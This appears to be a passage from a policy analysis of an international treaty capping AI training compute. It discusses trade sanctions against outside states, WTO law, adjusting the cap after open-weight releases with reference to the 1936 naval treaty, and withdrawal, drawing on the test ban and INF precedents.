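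For example, if the other rich countries formed a club with a $25 carbon price and no tariff, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining. If the club had a 4% tariff, the United States would gain $44.1 billion a year by joining. The difference comes from avoiding $15.6 billion in trade losses and gaining $36.7 billion from taxing imports from countries still outside. Members profit from a small tariff because foreign sellers bear part of it, which makes the threat to impose one more credible than the threat of most sanctions.

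The club fails at high carbon prices because membership becomes much more expensive while the penalty for staying out stays the same. A training cap would probably have the same problem. A state might accept a cap of 10^27 FLOP to avoid a tariff, since that cap might hardly affect its companies, but the same tariff might not be enough to make it accept a cap of 10^24.

The model also assumes that every ton of carbon does the same damage, so a club that covers most emissions achieves most of the benefit. Nordhaus acknowledges that a catastrophic threshold would raise different issues. If a single outside project could cause a catastrophe, as MIRI fears, a club of every state but one could still fail.

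Nordhaus also assumes that new trade rules forbid retaliation. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) drops that assumption and lets outsiders retaliate with their own trade taxes. It still finds that a club could achieve between 33% and 68% of the ideal cut in emissions, depending on who starts it. The highest figure requires the European Union, the United States and China to start it together. Border taxes based on the carbon in each import, without any threat to outsiders, achieve only 3.4% of the ideal cut. Both the model and the Montreal case suggest that trade measures achieve more by getting states to join than by correcting prices at the border.

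### How much trade an outside state would have to lose

A trade measure changes a government's decision if the state loses more income from lost exports than it gains by staying outside the treaty. Suppose each dollar of lost exports costs the state only 25 cents of income, because its workers and factories can partly switch to other customers. Suppose also that each percentage point of tariff reduces its exports to the parties by 2%.

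The table compares a small state with one with China's level of trade. China exported goods worth about $3.6 trillion in 2024, and the example assumes that two thirds of that would go to treaty parties. The figures for the gains from staying outside the treaty are invented.

| | Small state | State with China's trade |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly exports to the parties | $100 billion | $2.4 trillion |
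| Yearly gain from staying outside | $2 billion | $100 billion |
| Lost exports that would cancel the gain | $8 billion | $400 billion |
| Share of exports to the parties | 8% | 17% |
| Tariff needed | 4% | About 8% |

The two tariffs are fairly close, but China could retaliate much more heavily than the small state. Assuming again a loss of 25 cents per dollar, the parties would together lose $2 billion if the small state cut its imports from them by $8 billion, and $100 billion if China cut its imports by $400 billion. China could also withhold goods that the parties can't easily replace, such as rare earths.

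No single importer could apply this much pressure to China. Nordhaus estimates that a 1% American tariff on Chinese goods would reduce China's income by 0.018%, or about $3.4 billion in a $19 trillion economy. At that rate, a 10% tariff would cost China $34 billion, about a third of the assumed gain.

The parties would need much less pressure if they asked an outside state only to stop releasing the weights of models trained above the cap. Suppose ten of its companies each gave up $150 million a year in hosting fees by keeping their weights private. Trade measures would outweigh that $1.5 billion loss if they cut the state's exports by more than $6 billion, which is only 0.25% of the larger state's sales to the parties. Ending the releases would also reduce the government's foreign influence, which is hard to price. The Montreal Protocol's exemption for outside states that comply is a model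 for this bargain, though the condition here would be narrower than full compliance with the cap.

### Goods that never pass through customs

Customs officials can stop shipments of CFCs or tuna at the border, but a person in a treaty state can download a model's weights without going through customs. The developer usually earns nothing from the download, so even a 100% tariff on it would raise no money and cost the developer nothing.

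A treaty could try to restrict trade in the same three steps as Montreal. The first would cover the model itself. The second would cover products that contain a model, such as a car that runs a small derivative of the original. The third would cover anything people made with the model's help, including software, medicines and cars that contain no AI. The CFC experts gave up on the third step because they couldn't detect how manufacturers had made a product. Inspectors would find it even harder to tell which model an engineer had consulted.

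The parties would therefore have to restrict something else that the outside state sells. Paid AI services have the closest connection to the release. The parties could also forbid their own companies to rent cloud computing in an outside state, which would discourage those companies from moving training runs there. This would hurt a small country that had built data centres for foreign customers, but not one whose own companies used all the capacity. Tariffs on unrelated goods, such as clothes and furniture, would apply the most pressure but be the hardest to justify.

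Trade measures also work slowly. ICCAT banned bluefin from Belize and Honduras about two years after naming them, and South Korea joined the Montreal Protocol three years after it took effect. A late change of policy still helped in those cases, because each tonne of CFCs or tuna added only a little to the damage. But a single open-weight release makes the whole model permanently available. A trade measure could influence only later releases, so the treaty would have to define compliance in terms of those, perhaps as two years without another above-cap release.

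### An import ban on AI services

MIRI proposes that treaty members ban imports of AI services developed in non-party countries. Without a ban, companies there could undercut firms in treaty states by spending less on safety and monitoring, and the firms that lost business would lobby their governments against the treaty. MIRI expects companies in outside states to lobby against it too, because they would profit from more powerful AI without having to pay for the damage from a catastrophe. It also suggests giving poorer members technical and financial help.

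The ban is a reasonable way to protect companies that obey the cap. Foreign services have to advertise and take payments, so regulators could find most of the large ones. But the ban would put little pressure on a government. Even if all of Moonshot's roughly $300 million a year in revenue came from treaty states, the loss would be about 0.01% of the $2.4 trillion in the example above.

The ban could also encourage companies to publish their weights. A company that can't sell access in the treaty states has less to lose there by giving the model away. Zhipu already publishes partly because it expects few Americans to buy its service. To avoid this, the parties would have to treat licence fees and revenue shares as imports too, so that Moonshot could not replace lost subscription revenue with payments from American clouds. They would also need national bans on hosting, or domestic hosts could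 offer the model and keep all the revenue.

MIRI's wording would cover every AI service from an outside state, even one from a small translation company whose models are far below the cap. This breadth might be useful because it would give harmless exporters a reason to press their government to join, as South Korea's electronics industry had. But if the same ban applied at 10^23 FLOP as at 10^26, developers would have no commercial reason to stay below the cap. A ban only on services that use above-cap models would give companies a reason to comply even if their government refused to join.

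### World trade law

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) keep their trading rights even when other members sign a treaty without them. For goods, the main rules are in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Article I requires each member to treat every other member's products as well as it treats any country's. Article XI forbids most import and export bans. The OECD notes that the Montreal Protocol could conflict with these rules because it treats parties and non-parties differently, but no government had brought a case by 1997. By then, hardly any country with much to lose was still outside the protocol. A training cap that left out China or the United States would face a much stronger opponent.

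Article XX of the GATT contains general exceptions, including one for measures necessary to protect human life or health. A member that relies on an exception may not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or use the exception to disguise protectionism. The parties might be able to defend a ban on a model that helped people make biological weapons, but they would find it harder to show that a tariff on unrelated goods, such as furniture, was necessary to protect life or health.

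Some of the hardest trade disputes have been over rules about how foreign products are made. *U.S. Trade Embargo on Mexican Tuna* describes an American law that allowed imports only if the foreign fleet killed no more than twice as many marine mammals as the American fleet. A GATT panel rejected the embargo in 1991, partly because the way fishermen caught the tuna did not change the tuna itself. The WTO's Appellate Body was more flexible in 1998, when it considered an American ban on shrimp from countries that didn't protect sea turtles. It accepted that such a rule could fall under Article XX but found that the United States had applied it unfairly, by negotiating seriously with some countries and not others. The United States changed its approach and won a later challenge.

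A cap on training compute regulates how a product is made, and customers might be unable to tell an above-cap model's answers from a permitted model's. The parties would have a better case for trade measures if tests showed that the model itself was dangerous. They should also offer every outside state the same negotiations and exempt any that complies. A paper listed by the FAO similarly recommends an open and non-discriminatory process for measures against illegal fishing, so that other countries don't suspect disguised protectionism.

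AI services would probably come under a separate agreement, the General Agreement on Trade in Services, which has similar exceptions. A member's freedom to block foreign suppliers depends partly on which sectors it has promised to open. In 2005, Antigua won much of a case against American restrictions on online gambling. The Appellate Body held that a complete ban amounted to a quota of zero in a sector the United States had promised to open. The United States argued that it was protecting public morals, but it couldn't show that it applied the same restrictions to domestic companies taking bets on horse races. A treaty state that banned services based on Kimi K3 while its own companies sold Fable 5 would face a similar objection.

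The security exception in GATT Article XXI is broader. It allows a member to do what it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies, but in 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that panels may check whether an emergency exists. The treaty's parties could more easily describe a project close to superintelligence as an emergency than the release of another commercial model. Article XXI also protects action that members take under the UN Charter to maintain peace, so a binding Security Council resolution would give the parties a stronger legal basis for trade measures.

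Nordhaus would rather amend trade law openly than stretch the existing exceptions. But every WTO member must accept an amendment to GATT Article I, so one outside state could block it. The treaty's parties might go ahead without an amendment. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can therefore often prevent a final ruling by appealing. This makes it easier for the parties to impose a legally doubtful measure, but it gives the target less reason to wait for the WTO's permission before retaliating.

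### Retaliation

Barrett describes how a threat of retaliation changed American policy. In 2002, the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the WTO ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that both parties hoped to win in the 2004 presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. Barrett concludes that the WTO's enforcement can work. An outside state could use the same method against a training cap by targeting only products that matter to wavering members.

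The targeted state could also retaliate by encouraging its companies to publish more models. Any weights published during a tariff war would remain public after both sides removed their tariffs. The danger would be greatest if the parties imposed their full penalty after the first release, since the state would then have little to lose from a second. They could instead begin with a small tariff, raise it after each further release of a model trained above the cap, and remove it after a fixed period without one.

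## Raising or lowering the cap

The parties can also respond to the release of a model trained with more compute than the cap allows by changing the cap. They might raise it because the model's abilities are now available despite the cap, or lower it because developers can now build on that model to produce more capable ones with the same amount of compute.

### The case for a higher cap

The argument for raising the cap to the level of a published model is that the capability the cap was meant to keep out of the world is now public. Forbidding the parties' own companies to train to the same level would therefore cost them business without protecting anyone.

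Some caps have a different purpose. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence. Because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, they set a conservative limit of 10^24 FLOP to stop companies well before that point, without claiming that every model above the limit is dangerous. A public model at 10^25 FLOP doesn't make it any safer to train a larger one. If people used the public model for several years without serious harm, the parties could reasonably conclude from its safety record that 10^24 FLOP had been too strict, but they could have learned the same from a closed model.

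A capability can also be public without being widely used. Few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves, so most would never use it if the parties banned hosting it. If the parties instead let their own companies train and sell an equally good model, millions might use its capabilities.

The parties could at least supervise a closed model through its developer. This partly favours a higher cap, because customers who would otherwise run K3 in private might switch to a supervised service. In July 2026, offering such a service would have required no new training, because closed models better than K3 were already on sale and the MIRI draft would have let companies keep running them. The argument for a higher cap gets stronger once a published model overtakes every closed model in the treaty states. Even then, the parties could license one supervised training run without raising the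 cap for everyone.

### How far the cap would have to rise

Suppose the parties decide to match K3 two years after its release and raise the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, roughly what K3 took to train. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, a model as good as K3 would by then take only about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP (10^25 ÷ 9). The new cap would therefore allow models that would have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP when K3 came out. To allow only models as good as K3, the parties would need to raise the original cap by about 11%.

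The right increase is therefore the compute that the parties' own developers would need to reach the published model's level. This amount falls with time. It might be close to 10^25 in the first months, especially if the treaty's restrictions on research had left those developers with older methods. After a year, it would fall to about 3.3 × 10^24.

### Letting outsiders move the cap

If the cap rose whenever an outsider published a larger model, any outside company able to train one could raise it for every party. Suppose an outside company publishes a model every six months, each trained with three times the compute the cap then allows, and the parties always raise the cap to match. After four releases, a cap of 10^24 would reach 8.1 × 10^25. A company inside the treaty would also have a reason to secretly fund a foreign laboratory, because a single release would let the company train larger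 models at home.

The effect of an automatic increase on outside states depends on what they want. A spoiler would publish more, because each release would weaken the treaty. A free rider that was using the treaty to catch up might publish less, because a higher cap would let the leaders pull ahead again. An ordinary competitor would probably pay little attention to the rule. The parties can rarely tell these three apart, so relying on an automatic increase to discourage releases would be a large risk.

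### The case for a lower cap

A strong public model lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose distilling K3 cuts the compute needed fivefold, which is within the range Epoch AI thinks likely. A developer who used K3's outputs could then use 10^24 FLOP to reach a level that would take 5 × 10^24 from scratch, which is about the training compute Scher and colleagues estimate for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. To restore the cap's original effect, the parties would have to lower it from 10^24 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

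The other limits in the draft would have to fall too:

| Limit | In the draft | After a fivefold cut | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | Fewer large runs |
| Further training of an existing model | 10^23 FLOP | 2 × 10^22 FLOP | About 32 billion tokens for K3, down from 160 billion |
| Start of monitoring | 10^22 FLOP | 2 × 10^21 FLOP | Sixteen H100s get there in 35 hours, down from a week |
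| Largest unregistered cluster | 16 H100s | About 3 H100s | Most eight-chip servers need registration |

The last row shows the point at which this policy stops being workable. If the limit on clusters then had to fall threefold each year to keep up with better methods, it would drop below one H100 in about a year. Scher and colleagues warn that if this trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

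A general reduction would also be unfair to developers who train from scratch without using K3. The parties could instead apply the lower limits only to runs that use the published model's weights or outputs, but inspectors could check this only in runs large enough to be monitored.

Lowering the cap also gives outsiders some control over it. A foreign company could tighten the limits on its rivals in treaty states by publishing a model, without affecting its own limits. That would increase the pressure on those states to leave the treaty. Lowering the cap only for training runs that use the published model would reduce this problem, since rivals could avoid the tighter limit by not using the model.

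The parties can combine the two policies, but they would need to count the effects together. If they raised the cap to 10^25 FLOP and let developers distil K3, which cuts training compute fivefold, developers could train models that would otherwise take 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

### The battleship treaty of 1936

Negotiators faced a similar problem with battleships in the 1930s. The Washington treaty of 1922 had limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. Japan, one of its five members, then withdrew from the system. Britain, France and the United States went ahead without it and signed the Second London Naval Treaty on 25 March 1936. Its full text, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, contains two different rules for adjusting the limits to what outsiders did. (Article 29 states that nothing in the treaty is a precedent for any future treaty.)

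The simpler rule was in Article 4, which kept the 35,000-ton limit but lowered the maximum gun calibre to 14 inches. If any member of the 1922 treaty had not agreed to 14 inches by 1 April 1937, the maximum calibre would automatically return to 16.

By January 1937, according to a State Department telegram, Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union had also agreed to the 14-inch limit, with an exception for two Soviet ships. Japan was the only major naval power still holding out. Cordell Hull (1937), the American secretary of state, reported that Japan refused because it would not accept limits on the type of ship without limits on the number. Japan was poorer and could not match America's shipyards, so it had more to gain from a few very powerful ships. A country with fewer chips could object to a training cap on similar grounds, since the cap limits the size of each run but not how many models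 a country with plenty of chips may train.

Japan formally refused on 27 March 1937, according to Hansard (1937), the record of British parliamentary debates, and the limit rose to 16 inches. Britain could not use the higher limit straight away. Matthew Wright, a historian writing for Navy General Board, explains that Britain had needed to order the guns for its 1937 ships by late 1936, so it built five battleships with 14-inch guns. The Americans were on a different schedule and could still give their new ships larger guns.

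### The escalator clause

Under Article 25, if a non-party authorised, built or bought a ship that broke the limits on size or guns, each party could depart from those limits as far as it thought its national security required. It first had to tell the other parties exactly what it planned and why. All the parties would then consult and try to keep the departures small. Three months after the first notice, every party was free to depart from the limits unless they had agreed otherwise.

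Early in 1938, there were persistent reports that Japan was building oversized ships. Hansard (1938) records a question in Parliament about 43,000-ton battleships. On 5 February, Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for explicit assurances that the reports were false. According to Hansard, the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament that Japan declined a week later and refused to discuss future limits.

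The three governments believed the reports but could not prove them. In a telegram on 8 March, Hull (1938) admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a ship that would justify using Article 25. A few days later, he suggested that the parties could argue that Japan's refusal to give information left them no choice but to accept the reports. They therefore treated Japan's silence as grounds for escalation.

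They then disagreed about what should replace the old limit. The United States at first wanted no limit. Joseph Kennedy, the American ambassador in London, reported that the French feared an open-ended race that might spread to smaller ships. The British insisted that any reasonable limit, even a high one, would be better than none. They wanted about 40,000 tons, partly because their home dockyards could not take the wider ships that they would need to build under a 45,000-ton limit.

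In May, Hull offered 45,000 tons as the lowest limit the United States could accept. When the British kept arguing, he told Kennedy to give them a choice between that limit and complete freedom for every party. The three governments signed a protocol on 30 June 1938 that set the limit at 45,000 tons and kept the 16-inch gun limit. According to Hansard, the navy minister, Duff Cooper, told Parliament that the figure was higher than Britain had wanted and that Britain would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being. Britain signed a similar protocol with Germany the same day. Italy joined in December, according to the treaty record for the *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

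### What the higher limit achieved

The reports about Japan were true, but they greatly understated the size of its ships. Japan had begun building the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, with a planned displacement of 64,000 tons and 18.1-inch guns. The parties had raised their limit by 10,000 tons, to 45,000, but would have had to raise it by 29,000 to match *Yamato*. In his telegrams, Hull explained the 45,000-ton figure by America's own needs, so the United States, the party that wanted the largest ships, influenced the new limit more than Japan's ships did.

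The United States built its *Iowa* class to the new limit. Britain began two *Lion*-class ships of about 40,550 tons in 1939 but never finished them. After the war began that September, Britain and several Dominions suspended the treaty under a separate clause, as the State Department told its ambassador in France. On 2 October, after the higher limit had lasted 15 months, the United States suspended its own obligations, citing the other suspensions (Hull, 1939).

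The case shows that governments can replace a broken limit with a higher one and keep their treaty, even when they disagree about the figure. The war came too soon to tell whether the new limit would have held for long. There is little sign that either rule restrained Japan, which refused the gun limit knowing that its rivals would then be free to build larger guns.

The argument for raising a training cap is also weaker than the battleship comparison suggests, because the parties can download a model the day an outside company publishes it. Japan's ships were a threat because only Japan had them, so the other navies had to build their own to keep up. A large model that an outside state kept secret would be much closer to *Yamato* and would give the parties a stronger reason to raise their cap.

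The British argument that a high limit is better than none still applies. If companies in the treaty states were about to persuade their governments to leave, a modest increase in the cap might save the rest of the treaty. But the parties would be making that concession to their own members, and they should judge it by whether those members would otherwise leave.

### MIRI's 30-day rule

MIRI proposes a much faster procedure. The treaty's technical body could immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of clusters that need registration and the boundaries of banned research if waiting would create a security risk. MIRI mentions developments in non-party states as a possible reason. The change would be effective for 30 days unless the Council objects, but MIRI leaves it unclear what happens after that. In the annotated draft published with *If Anyone Builds It*, the change lapses after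 30 days unless the council approves it.

| | 1936 gun limit | 1936 escalator clause | MIRI's emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A named state fails to agree by a deadline | An outsider authorises, builds or buys an oversized ship | Waiting would create a security risk |
| Who decides | Nobody, since the change is automatic | Each party for itself | The technical body, subject to the council |
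| Delay | Until the deadline | Three months from the first notice | None |
| New limit | Fixed in advance | Whatever each party thinks it needs, unless they agree on a figure | Chosen at the time |

Three months would be a long wait in AI. K3's weights, for example, came out 11 days after the model launched. MIRI's rule is fast enough, but it depends heavily on the council. In the annotated draft, 10 of the 15 council members make a quorum, so as few as six votes could keep a change in force. The council in Scher and colleagues' draft starts with only the United States and China, and either government could veto a reduction that hurt its own companies.

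MIRI's summary doesn't limit the emergency power to reductions, but it should. A temporary reduction delays some training runs by a month, but a company can use a temporary increase to train a larger model and keep it after the parties restore the old cap. About 9,800 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic would reach 10^25 FLOP in 30 days.

### What should trigger a change

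A treaty could specify in advance what evidence would justify changing the cap. Three plausible measures are what the published model can do, how much compute its developer used, and how many people can run it.

Capability is the most relevant measure, and testers can examine a published model without its developer's help. Suppose the trigger is completing the simulated attack on a company network in at least half of all attempts. K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, so it would not have met the trigger, but the two best closed models would have met it if someone had published them. Ten attempts are too few, because a model that succeeds 40% of the time would still have about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times. With 100 attempts, its chance of reaching 50 successes falls to about 3%. At K3's prices, those attempts would cost at most $150,000. Testers should also try versions with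 further training, since a model's first users may not discover everything it can do.

Training compute is much harder to verify, because the parties would depend on what the developer told them. A company that wanted the cap to rise could overstate its compute, and one that feared sanctions could understate it. If a developer stays silent, the parties could assume the worst, as governments did in 1938. That is a sensible precaution when deciding whether to lower the cap, but if the parties also used it to decide whether to raise the cap, an outsider could bring about an increase by publishing a model and refusing to answer questions.

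The number of people able to run the model depends on the treaty's rules as well as the price of hardware. Scher and colleagues' definition of a cluster covers memory as well as speed, so anyone with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory must register, however slow the chips are. Twenty H20s holding K3 would therefore need registration, although the annotated draft would miss them because it counts only speed. K3's file is slightly too large for an unregistered cluster, but storing its weights in three bits each instead of four would shrink it to about 1,050 gigabytes, which would fit. The number of possible users can therefore jump months after a release, and the parties would have to keep checking it.

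Even with an accurate count of users, the parties wouldn't know which way to move the cap. If many people can run the model, the cap does less to keep its abilities out of use, which favours raising it. But more people can also build on the model, which favours a lower limit on further training.

The parties should therefore require less evidence to lower a limit than to raise one. The technical body could lower the limit for runs that use a published model as soon as tests showed a dangerous new ability, and the council would have 30 days to confirm the change. An increase should require repeated tests showing that the published model is better than any closed model in the treaty states, evidence that many people are using it despite any bans, and the council's approval after a notice period. The increase should apply only to supervised training of closed models, with a maximum written into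 the treaty. K3 would not have met the first condition, because the parties' companies already had better models.

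## When the cap has failed

A cap on training compute can fail in three ways. Most frontier training may move to states outside the treaty. The public may gain the dangerous ability the parties wanted to keep out of reach. Or the parties may stop wanting the treaty. An open-weight release by an outside state can contribute to all three, but each can happen without the others.

### Signs of failure

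| What has failed | Observable sign | How it could happen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of frontier training | Outside states own more than half of the computing power in clusters large enough to train a frontier model | Outsiders train large models but keep them on their own servers, with safeguards |
| Protection from a dangerous ability | A downloadable model passes a test that the parties chose in advance | A small laboratory reaches the ability with less compute than the cap allows |
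| Consent of the parties | A party gives notice of withdrawal, blocks inspectors or builds clusters it has no permitted use for | A new government thinks the danger is exaggerated, though no outsider is close to catching up |

The share of computing power held outside the treaty is a more informative test of coverage than a count of new models, and the parties could estimate it from chip sales, satellite images and power use. Counting models would be a poor test because companies in the treaty states would have stopped training larger ones, so outsiders could produce most of the new models even with a tiny industry.

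Protection depends on what the public can do, so the cap has not failed when a closed model passes the test but stays behind its developer's safeguards. It also has not failed when an open model trained above the cap does not pass. Kimi K3 would not have passed if the parties had required success in half of all simulated network attacks.

One party can also lose interest and leave while the rest stay. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the United States has withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement twice, which no other country has done. A training cap would be more fragile, because either the United States or China could undo most of its benefit by leaving.

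### The test ban of 1963

The parties to the Partial Test Ban Treaty stayed in it even though two outside states openly carried out tests it banned. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in August 1963. It bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allows them underground. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that 108 countries signed in the following years, but not France or China. China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and held 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. France held 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific.

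The treaty still covered most testing. Its three founders had conducted 231 atmospheric tests from 1953 to 1958, or about 38 a year. France and China together averaged about four a year from 1964 to 1980. One aim of the treaty was to reduce radioactive fallout, and each test that a party gave up did so regardless of what France and China did.

The treaty did much less to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, its other main aim. President Kennedy was especially worried about China. His officials considered joint military action with the Soviet Union against the Chinese programme, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ignored their hints. China tested its first bomb 14 months after the signing.

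Neither superpower treated China's first nuclear test as a reason to leave the test ban treaty. On the day of the test, Johnson said in *Statement by the President on the First Chinese Nuclear Device* (1964) that it was no surprise, that American defence plans already allowed for it, and that people should not overestimate its military significance. According to a news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, he promised to keep supporting the treaty and called on China to join. Four days after the test, the Soviet ambassador suggested extending the ban to all environments, including underground, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1964).

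The Americans had prepared for outsiders before they ratified the test ban treaty. President Kennedy (1963) argued in *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that no other power could learn enough from its tests to offset America's ability to survive a nuclear attack and strike back. A month later, Kennedy (1963) promised in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* vigorous underground testing, better detection, strong weapons laboratories and constant readiness to resume atmospheric tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had made such commitments a condition of their support. The drawback was that underground testing became routine and the arms race continued.

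The negotiators also wrote the exit clause with outsiders in mind. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19* describes an American proposal to allow withdrawal only after a nuclear explosion in one of the banned environments. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, explained that anyone outside the three founding states could set off such an explosion. He also wanted a time limit, so that no party could use an old explosion to justify leaving. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, preferred broader wording that did not single anyone out.

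The withdrawal clause let a party leave on three months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. Both superpowers could therefore have left lawfully in 1964, but neither did.

### The missile treaty of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles under it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month*. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. In February 2019, the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia also suspended its obligations, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

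The official American statement, which Equipo Nizkor's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty on August 2, 2019* (2019) reproduces, calls Russia "solely responsible" for the treaty's end. But China was free to deploy the missiles that the treaty denied to the United States, and the Congressional Research Service (2019) reported that several analysts saw this as an American disadvantage. As the treaty ended, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo invited both Russia and China into new arms control talks, according to VOA. China's missiles probably made the treaty seem less worth saving, but nobody can tell whether the United States would have left over China alone.

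### Why one treaty outlasted the other

The clearest difference between the INF Treaty and the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests is that Russia cheated on the INF Treaty. That treaty had only two sides, so the breach left the United States giving up missiles and getting nothing in return. After 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union both stopped testing in the atmosphere, and each kept benefiting from the other's restraint.

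China was also a much weaker outsider in 1964 than in 2019. In 1964 it had exploded one device, and Johnson could say that American nuclear strength would remain enormously greater. By 2019 it had a large missile force. A training cap might similarly survive the first above-cap release from a state that was far behind, but come under much more strain once that state had the world's best models.

A third treaty suggests that outsiders can end an agreement even when no party to it cheats. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. The United States left in 2002 because, President Bush said, the treaty hindered it from protecting people against future attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states. The treaty restricted the defences that the United States wanted to build in response, whereas the test ban had left its parties free to respond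 to China with underground tests and more weapons.

A training cap could resemble either treaty. If the parties can defend themselves with models they already have, or with the published model itself, they can respond without leaving the agreement. If they need a larger model for defence, the cap prevents them from training it. They could reduce this danger by allowing a supervised exception for defensive models.

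They could also copy Kennedy's promise to stay ready to resume, by keeping trained staff and working data centres. That would reassure legislators at home but worry the other parties. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state with AI chips might break out of the treaty quickly, but could need a decade or more if the parties had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them.

### Legal ways out

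Under Article 54 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the parties can end a treaty at any time if they all consent, and a single party can leave in whatever way the treaty provides. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state that withdraws on either of those grounds must give 12 months' notice.

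The MIRI draft would last indefinitely, but a party could withdraw under an "extraordinary events" clause taken from arms control treaties. Each party decides for itself what counts, so a foreign above-cap release would probably be enough. A state that withdrew would have to give up its large clusters, however, and it would still be open to sabotage or attack if it worked towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could go further and install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters.

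A state might instead rely on Article 62, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. The original circumstances must also have been an essential basis of the parties' consent. Finke suggests that one likely case is an outside state gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the treaty's members.

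Governments may have joined only because nobody outside could overtake them, so that condition could plausibly have been essential to the bargain. The rest of the argument for a fundamental change of circumstances is weak. Anyone negotiating a cap today would foresee strong outsiders, which Scher and colleagues list among the reasons their agreement might fail. The obligation would not change much either, because the limit would still be 10^24 FLOP after a foreign release. Courts have also read the rule narrowly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to escape a treaty on building dams on the Danube.

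Timing could also be a problem. Under Article 65, a state relying on Article 62 must notify the others and normally wait at least three months for objections. But it can't wait too long after learning of the change, because under Article 45 it loses the right to invoke Article 62 if its conduct shows that it accepts the treaty as still in force.

Article 60 lets parties suspend or end a treaty after a serious breach, as the United States could have done with Russia. It doesn't apply when a non-party publishes a model, because the non-party hasn't breached the treaty.

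Under Article 44, a state that withdraws from a treaty must normally withdraw from all of it. A party that only wanted to train larger models would also have to leave the chip registers and inspections. Negotiators could avoid this by writing a separate exit clause for the cap. The parties could then stop limiting training and still know who owned large clusters, which would make it easier to bring the cap back later.

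### How much notice a party should give

Finke proposes a five-year treaty among China and the members of NATO. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which the parties could safely relax the cap. If they couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Finke recognises that a fixed term has a drawback, because companies confident that the treaty will expire can use its last years to prepare to train much larger models.

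Any party could withdraw earlier with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which an outside state that was far behind acquires enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The parties need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest plan for a frontier data centre of about a gigawatt takes 12 months, but the quickest completed so far took around four. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods across 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

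The calculation assumes a high limit, roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. Under the MIRI cap, an outsider could train a model at the limit in under six weeks with about 760 H100s, which would fit in an existing building. By Finke's reasoning, the notice period would then have to be shorter than four months. Scher and colleagues chose 12 months for a different purpose, to give inspectors time to make sure that the departing state can't build anything dangerous, so no single period serves both aims well.

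A short notice period for withdrawal also matters more when outside states keep their models secret, because the parties can download open models without leaving the treaty. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if every state with a realistic chance of developing frontier AI had joined.

### Preparing for abilities that are already public

Once people had downloaded a dangerous model, the treaty's parties would have to reduce the harm those people could do with it, because leaving the treaty would not delete their copies. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this adaptation, and recommends it alongside limits on what companies develop and release.

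In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains why such limits work badly against a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. Governments can watch the few companies that can afford to build the best model of the day, but as the cost of matching a given ability falls, they have to watch more and more people. Toner therefore recommends using the "adaptation buffer", the time between when an ability first appears in a frontier model and when it spreads to everyone, to adapt.

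For cyberattacks, Toner suggests training the operators of power grids and other essential services, building the newest models' skills into widely used security software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, Toner's suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring, and developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many viruses. Toner offers these as a sketch rather than an expert's list.

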